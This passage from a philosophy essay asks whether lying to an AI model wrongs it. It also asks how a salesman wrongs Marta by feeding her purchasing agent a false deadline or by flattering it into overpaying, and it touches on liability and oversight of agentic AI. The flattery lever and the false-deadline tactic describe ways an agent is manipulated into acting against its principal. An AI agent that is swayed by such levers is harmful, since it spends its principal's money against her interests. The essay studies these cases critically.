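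Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. According to her abstract, reproduced by Soziopolis (2023), most philosophers instead think they can identify what makes manipulation wrong without referring to any other wrong. If Gibert is right, Helen wrongs her assistant only if it has rights, such as a right to the truth. A critic can ask whether every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes a right that we have independent reason to believe in.

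Only Marcia Baron's suggestion about character avoids the question of standing. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing others. Someone who gets used to lying to a polite assistant might carry the habit into dealings with people, or might already have the vice. Helen could then have reason to reproach herself, even if the assistant has no grounds for complaint.

Nothing so far shows that the assistant has the standing these theories require, and most of the evidence that it has beliefs doesn't bear on whether it has that standing. Helen's lie may therefore be manipulation that wrongs nobody. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong by definition would have to deny that the lie was manipulation.

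### Wronging the person behind the agent

Unlike Helen's assistant, Marta has moral standing and loses money. Suppose coffee costs €11 a kilo elsewhere, and the agent has agreed to pay €15 for 50 kilos a month. Over the year, the contract costs her €2,400 more than buying elsewhere would.

If the agent has beliefs in the relevant sense, the salesman manipulated it by giving it false ones. He didn't change any of Marta's beliefs. She is in a similar position to the psychiatrist who had to admit Smith after Smith fooled the police. If the contract binds her, she pays the invoices knowing exactly what happened, because the salesman has left her no better option. That makes her a target of situational manipulation. If the agent has no beliefs, the salesman rigged a device she relied on, and her position is the same.

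Marta was wronged either way, and nearly every theory can explain why. She is €2,400 worse off, and the salesman got around her control over her own purchases. Sunstein (2025, *Evaluating Manipulation*) objects to manipulation partly because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake, and here the money at stake is Marta's, not the agent's. On Renzo's theory, the salesman turned a power to act that she had delegated against her. On Gibert's, he infringed whatever right people have against fraud. Noggle's theory fits the case less well, because the agent made the mistake and Marta suffers for it. Marta made a mistake herself only if she was wrong to trust the agent.

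A human buyer in the agent's place would also have a complaint, because the salesman would have lied to him and perhaps gotten him fired. Replacing that buyer with software may remove his complaint, but it doesn't weaken Marta's, so the salesman can't answer her by saying he only lied to a machine.

The case is harder if the seller tells no lies but praises the agent's taste in coffee, asks for €15 and gets it. Marta loses the same amount, but it is less clear which of her rights he has infringed, since sellers are allowed to be charming and to ask for high prices. If he knows that praise makes this kind of agent careless, he is still using a lever in Mills's sense to influence how the agent uses Marta's power to buy. As with the shopper's gullible agent, whether he wrongs her may depend on whether it is fair for her to bear that risk.

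Suppose instead that the same false deadline gets her coffee at €10 a kilo, because the salesman needs one more order before midnight. Marta saves €600 over the year. She can't complain of harm, but she might still object that he lied in order to spend her money. The lie about the hares raised the same problem, except that the person deceived there was also the one who gained, while here the agent is deceived and Marta gains.

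She may also have a claim against whoever made or supplied the agent. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that a single agent may combine a model, a framework that runs it, and tools from several different suppliers, so it can be hard to establish who controlled a decision. European Union law assigns duties by role, such as provider or deployer of a system. The revised Product Liability Directive confirms that software can count as a product for which liability doesn't depend on fault, but that alone doesn't mean the directive covers the cost of a bad contract.

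Marta could have been expected to supervise the agent only if she had a real opportunity to do so. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power and authority to intervene, an understanding of the situation, and procedures to follow. A person who sees only the final result may have missed the step that mattered. If Marta first heard of the deal when the agent reported that it had signed the contract she approved, she had no chance to stop it.
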